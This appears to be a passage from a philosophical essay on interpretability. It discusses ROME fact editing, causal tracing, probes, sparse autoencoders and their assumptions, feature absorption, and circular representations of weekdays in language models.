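Language models let researchers look for separable facts in networks that nobody had built by hand. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is tiny by present standards. Their first method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle" and they save all its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation vector to its saved value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carries information the answer depends on.

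Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the MLPs, whose contributions at the same position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of a subject and output what the model has memorised about it.

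They tested the idea by treating one weight matrix of an MLP as a memory like the one above, with subjects as keys and their properties as values. Their editing method, ROME, first finds the key $k_*$ for the subject by averaging the MLP's internal activations over several texts that end with its name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and changes the matrix to

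$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions the layer's other keys occupy, and multiplying by its inverse keeps the change away from heavily used directions. In the two-fact example, $C$ is the identity matrix, so it has no effect. To replace Seattle with a new value $v_*$, we then add $(v_* - y_1)x_1^{T}$ to the weight matrix. Our earlier deletion is the case where $v_*$ is zero.

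On a test with 10,000 records, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing with ROME and 99.8% after. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6% on the exact statement, but only 47.2% when the wording changed. ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases much better and mostly didn't affect other subjects. This result looks like the discovery that Ramsey and colleagues said would damage their case.

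### What an edited fact leaves behind

The edits did not carry over to everything that a belief would affect. For example, the edited model puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome but doesn't name the tower when the prompt starts from Rome. The matrix shows why we should expect this. It returns $y_1$ when given $x_1$, but when given $y_1$ it returns about (0, 3.54), which is nothing like $x_1$. Similarly, an association stored under the subject's name doesn't help when the prompt starts from the other term.

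Researchers have since measured how far edits spread to related facts. *SUIT* (2025) compares three editing methods on RippleEdits, a benchmark from 2024, using 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. The edited models correctly answered 19% to 26% of questions whose answers follow logically from the new fact. Two kinds of question required combining the new fact with another, and the methods scored 26% to 50% on one kind and zero on the other.

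When a question takes more than one step to answer, it matters where the edited fact comes in. Suppose we teach a model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and ask which country the tower is in. The new fact is the first step, and the model still has to get from Rome to Italy. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that models taught by fine-tuning, or by a method called CaKE, answer such questions correctly only about 30% of the time. When the new fact comes last, the answer is just the words the model was trained to produce. The paper attributes the low accuracy to how the fact was written into the model, and its own method does better on these questions than the unedited model does on the same chains with its original facts. So edited facts seem to be isolated at least partly because of the editing methods.

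*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about model editing by testing edited models on negated questions. If an edit teaches a model that someone's native language is English, the model should not answer "English" when asked which language is *not* their native one. The paper concludes that most of the apparent success of editing comes from shortcuts that push the model toward the target word whatever the question means.

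Something can be a belief even if its holder misses one of its consequences. Ramsey and colleagues say that Henry may know perfectly well that the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom. But Henry's lapse is occasional, while an edited model can fail on a whole class of questions. In these cases the edited fact is more discrete than a human belief usually is. If it isn't a belief, that is because too little else in the model depends on it.

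A successful edit also doesn't show how the model stored the original fact. A grid of numbers added to a matrix can be subtracted again, whatever else the matrix contains, so being able to insert and remove a fact does not show that facts acquired in training are separable. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that edits succeed in places where causal tracing finds little. They tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If facts are best edited where they are stored, edits to a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, the usual choice for the editing method ROME, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked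 well on average at every layer tested except the last. These results suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing whatever stored it.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) applied causal tracing to three prompts leading up to the Eiffel Tower's location and got three different layers, 12, 16 and 20. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that tracing picked out were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, even though three methods of locating the fact agreed with one another. Tracing seems to reliably show where recall happens during a given prompt, but it is a much weaker guide to where, or whether, a fact has its own place in the weights.

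### Dispositions, activation patterns and tacit knowledge

Some of the earliest replies to Ramsey and colleagues looked for beliefs in the network's patterns of activation rather than in its weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and other propositions produce other points, so perhaps each belief is a point. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last, whereas the network is in the relevant state only while it is processing the sentence. You have presumably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you have rarely thought about it. The network also has only one pattern of activation at a time, while people have many beliefs at once. This answer seems right about lasting beliefs, but a pattern of activation could still be a passing judgement, an occurrent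 attitude in Chalmers's terms.

The next suggestion was that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce the pattern, as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when dry. Dispositions do last, but Ramsey and colleagues objected that dispositions cannot act separately. If the same weights underlie the dispositions about the hotel and the train, they argued, it makes no sense to say that Clouseau used one and not the other. The two-fact matrix answers this objection for a simple linear memory, where we can calculate how much each fact contributed. In a network with many nonlinear layers, the contributions may not separate so cleanly, and we need experiments to find out whether they do.

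Other critics reject the first premise. Bogdan (2015) denies that common sense is committed to any particular architecture of the mind. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan points out that quantum physics does not vindicate our everyday ideas about tables and chairs, yet nobody concludes that there are no tables. If they are right, even a network as tangled as Network A could have beliefs. But then an interpretability researcher would learn little about what to look for inside a network from the fact that it has a belief.

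In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding (2025) proposes tacit knowledge as a state between explicit belief and mere behaviour. She builds on an account that Martin Davies developed in 1990 with connectionist networks in mind. Noam Chomsky had used the idea in 1965 to explain how speakers follow grammatical rules that they cannot state. Two networks might both answer "Paris" to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. One has memorised the answer to each question separately, while the other handles all the questions through a single internal mechanism, called a causal common factor. The networks behave identically until someone intervenes on them. Altering the common factor changes every answer about the tower's location, while altering one memorised answer changes only that answer. On this account, only the network with the common factor has tacit knowledge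 of where the tower is.

Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The system's inputs and outputs must be describable in terms of what they mean, inputs with similar meanings must share a causal common factor, and those inputs must have some property in common that activates the factor. He thought that distributed networks fail the third condition because their representation of a word such as "coffee" varies with the context. Budding replies that the inputs need not share an identical property, as long as a language model places inputs with similar meanings close together in its activation space and so processes them similarly. She treats ROME as preliminary evidence for common factors, since changing one association also changes the answers to paraphrases and mostly leaves answers about other subjects unchanged. She notes that neither result is perfect, that the findings of Hase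 and colleagues cast doubt on the locations, and that a common factor may extend over several layers.

Her proposal usefully weakens the demand for discreteness, because a common factor is always common to some particular set of questions. The editing experiments suggest that paraphrases of the question of where the Eiffel Tower is share a common factor. They also suggest that this factor does not extend to the reversed question and the questions that follow from the answer, or at least that ROME does not change any factor common to the whole set. A belief in the ordinary sense would have to cover most of that larger set. Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts that fit the pattern of subject, relation and object. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) says researchers favour such facts because they are the easiest to edit and score. It is still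 an open question whether a model's grasp of a procedure, or of what usually happens in restaurants, divides into separate items in the same way.

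## What do probes and sparse autoencoders assume about the form of a concept?

Researchers who edit facts start from a sentence they want a model to start or stop endorsing, but those who search for concepts often don't need one. Their main tools, the probe and the sparse autoencoder, require a concept to have a certain shape in activation space. They don't require anything inside the network to be true or false, or to be built like a sentence. Both tools could miss a concept with a different shape, even if it affects what the model does.

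### Labels chosen in advance

A probe is trained on examples labeled by whether a statement, such as "this passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge", is true of them. The statement is the researcher's description of the examples, so nothing in the network has to resemble it. The probe only needs a single flat boundary that, in every context, separates the activation vectors for examples where the statement is true from those where it is false.

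Choosing the label in advance is probably the more serious restriction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with reverse engineering, which starts from the parts of a network and works out what each one does. The paper considers reverse engineering necessary because networks can solve problems in ways that nobody would think to look for. For example, a small transformer learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, which rewrites numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect. Image models have also identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, so a probe for fish could score well on such photographs by detecting fingers.

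### Concepts as directions

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but they depend more heavily on the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that a network's activations on an input $x$ are approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i .$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly the concept is present. Sharkey and colleagues identify two core claims: the network represents several concepts together by adding their vectors, and it represents a more intense concept with a longer vector in the same direction.

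There is no obvious reason for a network full of nonlinear steps to represent combinations of concepts by addition. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested whether an image network does so in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They recorded its activation vectors for a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture containing both. The sum of the first two vectors came close to the third, as it did for photographs of a dog, a cat and the two animals together. Over ten further examples, the match was well above a baseline in the network's activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). This is a small test on one network, but it suggests that the additive structure comes from the network's processing, since adding two photographs pixel by pixel produces only a blur.

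Klindt and colleagues take their definition of this property from Smolensky, who stated it for propositions. A network has the property if its representation of "*p* and *q*" is its representation of *p* plus its representation of *q*. This additivity therefore doesn't favour concepts over propositions. But it leaves out arrangement. The sum of the vectors for *dog*, *bite* and *man* is the same whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog, so a network needs something more to represent the difference.

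### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with only two units has to keep track of three features, for bridges, fog and tolls. Their directions can't all be perpendicular, but the layer can represent them with three arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

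The dot product of any two of these is −1/2. To read off a feature, we take the dot product of its direction with the activation vector and replace a negative result with zero.

| Features active at strength 1 | Activation vector | Dot products with $d_1, d_2, d_3$ | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | $(1, 0)$ | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bridges and fog | $(1/2, \sqrt3/2)$ | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
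| Bridges, fog and tolls | $(0, 0)$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reading is exact when only one feature is present. When two equally strong features are present, each reads at half its strength, and when three are present, all of them read zero. Unequal strengths can be worse, because the weaker feature can disappear even when only two are present. If bridges are present at strength 1 and fog at 0.4, the reading for bridges is 0.8 and the reading for fog is −0.1, which becomes zero.

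How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is active on one input in twenty, independently of the others, only about 5% of inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, 57% do. A network can therefore use superposition with little interference when its features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active. In real layers, which have thousands of dimensions, each pair of directions can interfere far less than in this example.

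The example also shows why recovering the features requires assuming sparsity. Strengths of 1, 0 and 0 produce the vector (1, 0), but so do strengths of 2, 1 and 1. The activations are the same in both cases, so we choose the first description, which uses fewer features.

Whether large language models store features this way is harder to establish. Researchers often cite as evidence neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which superposition would produce. But Barez and colleagues point to a 2024 result that such neurons can appear even when a network has no more features than neurons. They add that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so finding them doesn't show that the network uses it.

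### What the autoencoder adds

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions like these when nobody knows them in advance. With $x$ now standing for the activation vector, its encoder computes the strength of item $i$ as

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

This resembles the reading procedure in the example, but the direction $w_i$ that detects a feature can differ from the direction $d_i$ the decoder uses to rebuild the vector. The constant $b_i$ can also act as a threshold that screens out weak interference. As before, training adds a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\lVert d_i\rVert$, to the reconstruction error.

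This design contains most of the method's assumptions about concepts, and nothing in it refers to truth or grammar. Each dictionary item has the same direction $d_i$ for every input. Items combine by addition and never have negative strength. The penalty reflects an expectation that few items are active at once. Researchers add another assumption when they give an item a single label and expect it to hold wherever the item appears. The label may not hold everywhere if a representation changes with context.

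The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strengths of features, an effect called shrinkage. If a single feature has true strength $a$ and a direction of length 1, the loss for an estimated strength $f$ is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. Later designs avoid shrinkage. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest items on each input. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each item and penalises the number of active items rather than their strength.

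### Some concepts or all of them?

The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is that some concepts are directions. Sharkey and colleagues consider it well supported by the success of probes, by experiments that steer a model along a direction, and by the interpretable items in dictionaries. The strong version is that all concepts are directions. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that this is false for some models. For instance, some concepts seem to lie along curves.

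An even more ambitious view, the strong feature hypothesis, is that every such direction has a meaning people can understand on its own, and that a long enough list of these directions would fully describe what the network computes. Few researchers may endorse this view explicitly, but some plans for AI safety seem to depend on it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, quote earlier hopes of listing every feature in a model, which might let researchers check that the model "will never lie". That check would work only if the list included every relevant feature.

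The strong feature hypothesis is open to doubt even if every representation is a direction. Many computer programs use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. A network could have a direction that does the same job. This direction would correspond to nothing in the text, so researchers could not understand it by collecting the passages on which it is active. They would have to know the procedure it is part of.

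A network may also know something without representing it explicitly. A chess program might always move its knights legally because of many small mechanisms, none of which represents the rule. Dennett argued that some knowledge must be like this. If the program found legal moves by consulting an internal statement of the rule, it would still need to know how to apply that statement, and it couldn't always do so by consulting another statement. A list of the network's features would therefore leave out its knowledge of how to use them.

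### Why a general feature can fall silent

Suppose a model represents the property of starting with S by a direction $p$ and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction $c$, both of length 1. Since "short" starts with S, its activation vector is $p + c$. The dictionary we want has one item for each direction. On "short", both items are active at strength 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$.

If the item for "short" has the direction $p + c$ instead, it can rebuild the vector alone. Because $p + c$ has length $\sqrt2$, the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. The item for initial S must now be inactive on this one word. The encoder can do this by detecting initial S with $p - c$, whose dot product is 1 with $p$ and 0 with $p + c$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower loss, so training favours it.

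*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect feature absorption and first produced it with artificial data. An autoencoder with four dictionary items was trained on vectors built from four perpendicular features. It recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, the item for the more general feature stopped activating on inputs that contained both, as in the calculation above.

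They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. In one autoencoder, item 6510 seemed to represent starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But on "short", which the model could spell, item 6510 was inactive, and item 1085, which is active on variants of "short", was active instead. Item 1085's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with a probe for initial S as item 6510's, but its activation on this word was about five times item 6510's usual activation, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off item 1085 changed the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other item did. This effect mostly disappeared when the researchers first removed the S component from the item's direction.

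Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, and no autoencoder they compared with linear probes classified first letters as well as the probes did. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it requires the general item to be completely inactive and one other item to dominate. Spelling is a useful test because the right answers are known, and many concepts that matter more form the same kind of hierarchy. An item for deception could be inactive on a common form of deception because that form has its own item. Examining the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature couldn't reveal such a gap, because one has to look for passages about the bridge on which the feature is inactive.

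Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one item with several narrower ones. For example, one of the Gemma autoencoders had separate items for words starting with a lowercase *l* and a capital *L*. Splitting is fairly harmless because someone who finds both items can combine them, but absorption leaves exceptions that are hard to predict from the label. Designers have tried to build hierarchy into the dictionary. One example is *Tree SAE* (2026), which uses the tests by Chanin and colleagues to measure both problems.

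### Is there one right dictionary?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes three conditions that the units found by autoencoders should meet if they are the network's true units. The list of units should be unique and complete, and each unit should be atomic, meaning that it has no smaller parts. The researchers tested the last two conditions on autoencoders of different sizes.

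To test whether a dictionary was complete, they compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 items. They inserted items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured whether the reconstruction improved. An item that improved it carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. The two kinds differed in how closely they resembled existing items, so the rest could be sorted by resemblance. Of the 1,536 items in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". The largest dictionary, 128 times the size of the smallest, cut the reconstruction error by a little more than half.

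The test for atomic units used a second autoencoder, trained on the 49,152 directions of an existing dictionary rather than on a model's activations. On average, it rebuilt each direction from four of 2,304 items. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into items for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the items that made up a direction, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct direction from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

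Leask and colleagues attribute such compounds to the sparsity penalty, using coloured shapes as an example. A dictionary with one item for each of three colours and three shapes has six items, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine items can give each combination its own item, so that only one is active. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, the penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$, as it does for the word "short". Enlarging the dictionary can therefore take it further from the parts the network uses. At the extreme, a dictionary with one item for every example in the data would reconstruct them all without explaining anything.

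The Einstein result is less conclusive than the coloured shapes result. The second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous scientists may lie in the rest. Researchers can divide a direction into parts, but this doesn't show that the model does so. One of the parts also concerns the spelling of Einstein's name. The model represents this when it reads "Einstein", but it is hardly part of the concept of the man, so the parts of a direction needn't be parts of a concept.

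### The same data, a different dictionary

Because training starts from random weights, two autoencoders can learn different dictionaries from the same data, even when the dictionaries are the same size. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. Each dictionary had 32,768 items. They paired items across the dictionaries to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its directions were close in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of items were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of a dictionary's items still appeared in no other. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 items trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30% of their items.

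Many of the items that another run did not find were still interpretable. One was for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it was active. The overlap between runs fell as dictionaries grew, rose with longer training, and was higher for autoencoders with the original penalty than for TopK designs. These differences help explain why earlier studies, which used smaller dictionaries, had found that over 90% of items were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations and shouldn't be taken for a list of the features a model really uses.

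A larger experiment has since made the instability look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each item reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%. Many items recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing unstable items did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable items as stable ones to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Unstable items also tended to concern the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable items.

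The unstable directions differed individually from run to run, but as a group they occupied much the same part of activation space each time. The random starting point may therefore determine how an autoencoder divides up a region that is really there. This consistency helps identify the region but is less useful for naming the concepts in it, and the unstable directions had an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space. It is also unclear how far the result extends to models the size of Llama 3 8B, where the overlap was much lower.

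### Shapes a design cannot find

Autoencoders of different designs differ for a more systematic reason. An item in an ordinary autoencoder is active on one side of a cutoff and inactive on the other. If three groups of activation vectors lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 along a line, any item that is active on the middle group is also active on at least one of the others. No single item can therefore represent a concept that covers only the middle group.

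In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out what each design assumes about how concepts are arranged. The ordinary design and JumpReLU both assume that a flat boundary can separate a concept from all others. TopK relies on differences in angle, and because it allows the same number of active items on every input, it also assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions. The researchers built an alternative called SpaDE, in which an item's activity depends on how close the activation vector is to a learned prototype. SpaDE can pick out the middle group and use more items for some concepts than for others.

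They first compared the four designs on artificial clusters of points in a plane. The best items of the ordinary and JumpReLU designs had F1 scores of 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but never above 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK did poorly on both clusters, and SpaDE reached 1 on both. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK reconstructed each cluster well only when it could use more items than the cluster had dimensions.

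SpaDE is designed to separate clusters, so tests on artificial clusters favour it, and the results on trained networks matter more. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had items that matched parts of speech perfectly, while the ordinary and JumpReLU designs scored lower. On an image network, it had items that perfectly matched a few of ten classes, including French horns and petrol pumps. SpaDE also assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can divide a concept too finely. Hindupur and colleagues don't present it as the best design. They argue that changing the design can reveal some concepts and hide others, so failing to find a concept with one autoencoder is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

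*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a special case of a more general picture, in which activations are still sums but each term can come from a curve or surface instead of a single direction. An autoencoder can cover a curve with many dictionary items, each active on a short stretch, and there are many equally good ways to do so. This would explain some of the disagreement between autoencoders trained from different random starting points. The picture also offers a partial defence of autoencoders, because a good reconstruction must preserve the shape of the curve, though one has to examine groups of dictionary items to see it.

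### What is a dictionary good for?

The best argument for autoencoders is that they find things nobody had thought to look for. One item in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet was active on a train tunnel under San Francisco Bay, an aqueduct near Wrexham and crowded approaches to bridges. Templeton and colleagues labelled it transit infrastructure, and probably no one would have trained a probe for that combination. Sharkey and colleagues even describe an item that tracked grammatical acceptability more accurately than the official annotations of the dataset it was tested on.

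Sparse methods were making representations easier to interpret well before language models. In one common test, people pick out the word that doesn't belong in a group. In a 2015 study that Klindt and colleagues review, people succeeded 57% of the time when the groups came from ordinary word vectors and 71% when they came from sparse versions of the same vectors. But an interpretable item isn't necessarily evidence about what a model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders produced items with plausible descriptions even when trained on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. Steering is better evidence, though it doesn't show that the item is a unique or basic unit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Position* that the dictionary as a whole gives a sparse description of the activations, but that more evidence is needed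 to show that the description is the only one.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. This fits the pluralism that Williams and colleagues defend, and it seems right when a researcher wants to find a concept and can then test it. One good dictionary item is enough to show that a model distinguishes the Golden Gate Bridge from other bridges, regardless of the other items.

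Showing that a concept is absent, or that a model isn't using it, requires a dictionary with no important gaps, and the available ones have large gaps. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million items, its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They add that the errors are partly predictable from the activations, so autoencoders seem to miss something structured as well as noise. What they miss can depend on the text used to train them. Autoencoders trained on the general text used for pretraining mostly lacked good items for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat conversations had them. A researcher with only the first kind might have concluded that a model had no concept of refusal, even though it was refusing requests.

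## Do language models use picture-like or map-like representations?

A dial with seven marks records that Tuesday falls between Monday and Wednesday, and that the week starts again after Sunday, because its marks come in the same order as the days. A list of dictionary items leaves this order out. If a network stores the days on something like a dial, a search for separate directions may therefore find all seven days and still miss how they fit together. Researchers have found circles, curves and rough maps in the activations of language models, but it is harder to show that the models use them as dials or maps.

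### Pictures, magnitudes and maps

Psychologists began arguing about picture-like representations in the 1970s. Stephen Kosslyn thought people use a depictive, or picture-like, representation when they imagine a scene, and Zenon Pylyshyn thought they use a "propositional", or language-like, one. The terminology of this debate is confusing, as Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani point out. Picture-like formats are also called "iconic" and "analogue", and "propositional" describes a format here, whereas Chalmers uses the word for contents that can be true or false.

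Pictures and sentences divide into parts differently. However you cut up a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, each piece shows some part of the scene. The sentence "The bridge is north of the city" has fixed constituents, such as "the bridge" and "north of the city". The fragment "is north of the" isn't one of them and doesn't stand for any part of the scene. Philosophers call the photograph's property the parts principle, and a representation that is iconic in the full sense satisfies it. *Analog Representation and the Parts Principle* connects this principle with what makes perception distinctive.

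In one of Kosslyn's experiments, people memorised a map of an imaginary island and then shifted their attention between landmarks in their mind's eye. This took longer when the landmarks were farther apart. Kosslyn saw this as evidence of an inner picture that has its own distances. Pylyshyn answered that people know longer journeys take longer, so they could reproduce the pattern without an inner picture.

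An analogue representation can be much simpler than a picture. Corey Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* gives the example of a thermometer. As the temperature rises, the column of liquid gets taller, whereas a digital display only swaps one string of digits for another. The change need not be smooth, so a clock whose hand ticks once a second is still analogue. A greyscale photograph extends the idea to more dimensions, because positions in the photograph mirror positions in the scene and the grey level at each point mirrors the brightness there.

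In a structural representation, relations between parts of the representation stand for relations between the things those parts represent. For example, the distance between two dots on a map stands for the distance between two towns. In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley argues that maps and thermometers are the same kind of representation and differ only in their number of dimensions.

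### When does a network use a structure?

In *Representation in LLMs*, Fintan Mallory argues that language models contain representations in several formats. Some are merely nominal. For example, the number that identifies the token "Tuesday" need not be close to the number for "Monday". Others are analogue or structural. Mallory distinguishes between these two, which Maley thinks is a mistake.

Mallory and Maley have settled part of their disagreement. Mallory had required a one-to-one matching between some of the vehicles and some of the things represented. He now accepts Maley's weaker condition, a homomorphism, which must preserve relations but can map several items to one. For example, a thermometer that moves in whole degrees has only 101 heights from 0 to 100 °C, so each height must represent a range of temperatures.

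Mallory still holds that a representation is structural only if some operation exploits the relations between its vehicles. For example, a heating system might use thermometers in two rooms. If it checks whether each column is above a certain mark, it uses both heights but not the relation between them. If it opens a vent whenever one column is taller than the other, it uses the relation between the columns to respond to the relation between the temperatures. The columns mirror the temperatures equally well in both cases, but only the second case meets Mallory's condition.

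Maley sets aside the question of what makes something a representation, so his aims partly differ from Mallory's. Mallory's distinction seems more useful for searching inside a network, because mirrored structure is easy to find. Maley points out that one could pair 0 °C with 12 cm, 1 °C with 44 cm and 2 °C with 5 cm, then invent an ordering of heights that makes the mapping a homomorphism. He excludes such cases by requiring magnitudes with an order of their own. But an activation space has a vast number of directions, and some may have the right order by accident.

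Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adds that a structure may mirror one thing only because it mirrors another. Texts often mention neighbouring cities together, so a layout that resembles geography might reflect which names occur together. Williams argues that a correspondence supports a claim about representation only if the system uses it in a way that explains its success at some task. His example is place cells in a rat's brain, each most active in a particular location. Cells for adjacent places tend to be active together, and in several models of route planning, the rat uses these links to find the shortest path.

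Transformers could use such relations through attention, which compares the vectors of different tokens by taking dot products. The relation between two vectors can therefore affect the output. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress the preceding text into a single vector and have no such step.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for geography and history in Llama-2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of places and events through each model and saved the activation vector at the last token of each name. With the vectors as the rows of a matrix $A$ and the true coordinates or dates in $Y$, they found the weights $W$ that minimise

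$$\lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 .$$

The second term discourages large weights. This probe is like the one for the bridge, except that it outputs numbers instead of yes or no. The probes could recover locations and dates from the activations. Williams describes the result for time as an ordering, in which an event's position along certain dimensions falls between those of earlier and later events.

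This result alone doesn't pass the exploitation test, because the researchers' probe multiplies by $W$ and the model might never compare two places by their coordinates. A stronger experiment would shift a town's vector along the latitude direction and check whether the model then gives the wrong answer about which of two towns is farther north. Latitude and longitude could also be two ordinary directions, with no curve needed, so a model could have this sort of map and still fit the linear representation hypothesis.

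### The week as a circle

The days of the week are different, because they repeat. Number them from $k = 0$ for Monday to $k = 6$ for Sunday, and place them on a circle of radius 1:

$$v_k = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

Adding two days to any day is now a rotation by $4\pi/7$, or about 103 degrees. For example, Saturday is at $10\pi/7$, and the rotation takes it to $14\pi/7 = 2\pi$, which is Monday's position.

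A single direction can't represent the days of the week with the same distance between every pair of neighbouring days, including Sunday and Monday. If each day were a distance $d$ from the next on a line, going once round the week would take seven steps of $+d$ or $-d$ and end where it began. But seven such steps always add up to an odd multiple of $d$, which is never zero. Putting the days in order leaves Sunday six steps from Monday, and folding the week to bring those two together puts Sunday between Monday and Tuesday.

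In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such shapes in real models. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. The two coordinates of the circle are not independent. For example, when the first is 1, the second must be 0.

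Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a measure of irreducibility. The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret, and they did not know whether few exist or their method missed them.

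Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although its representations of weekdays and months also form circles, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

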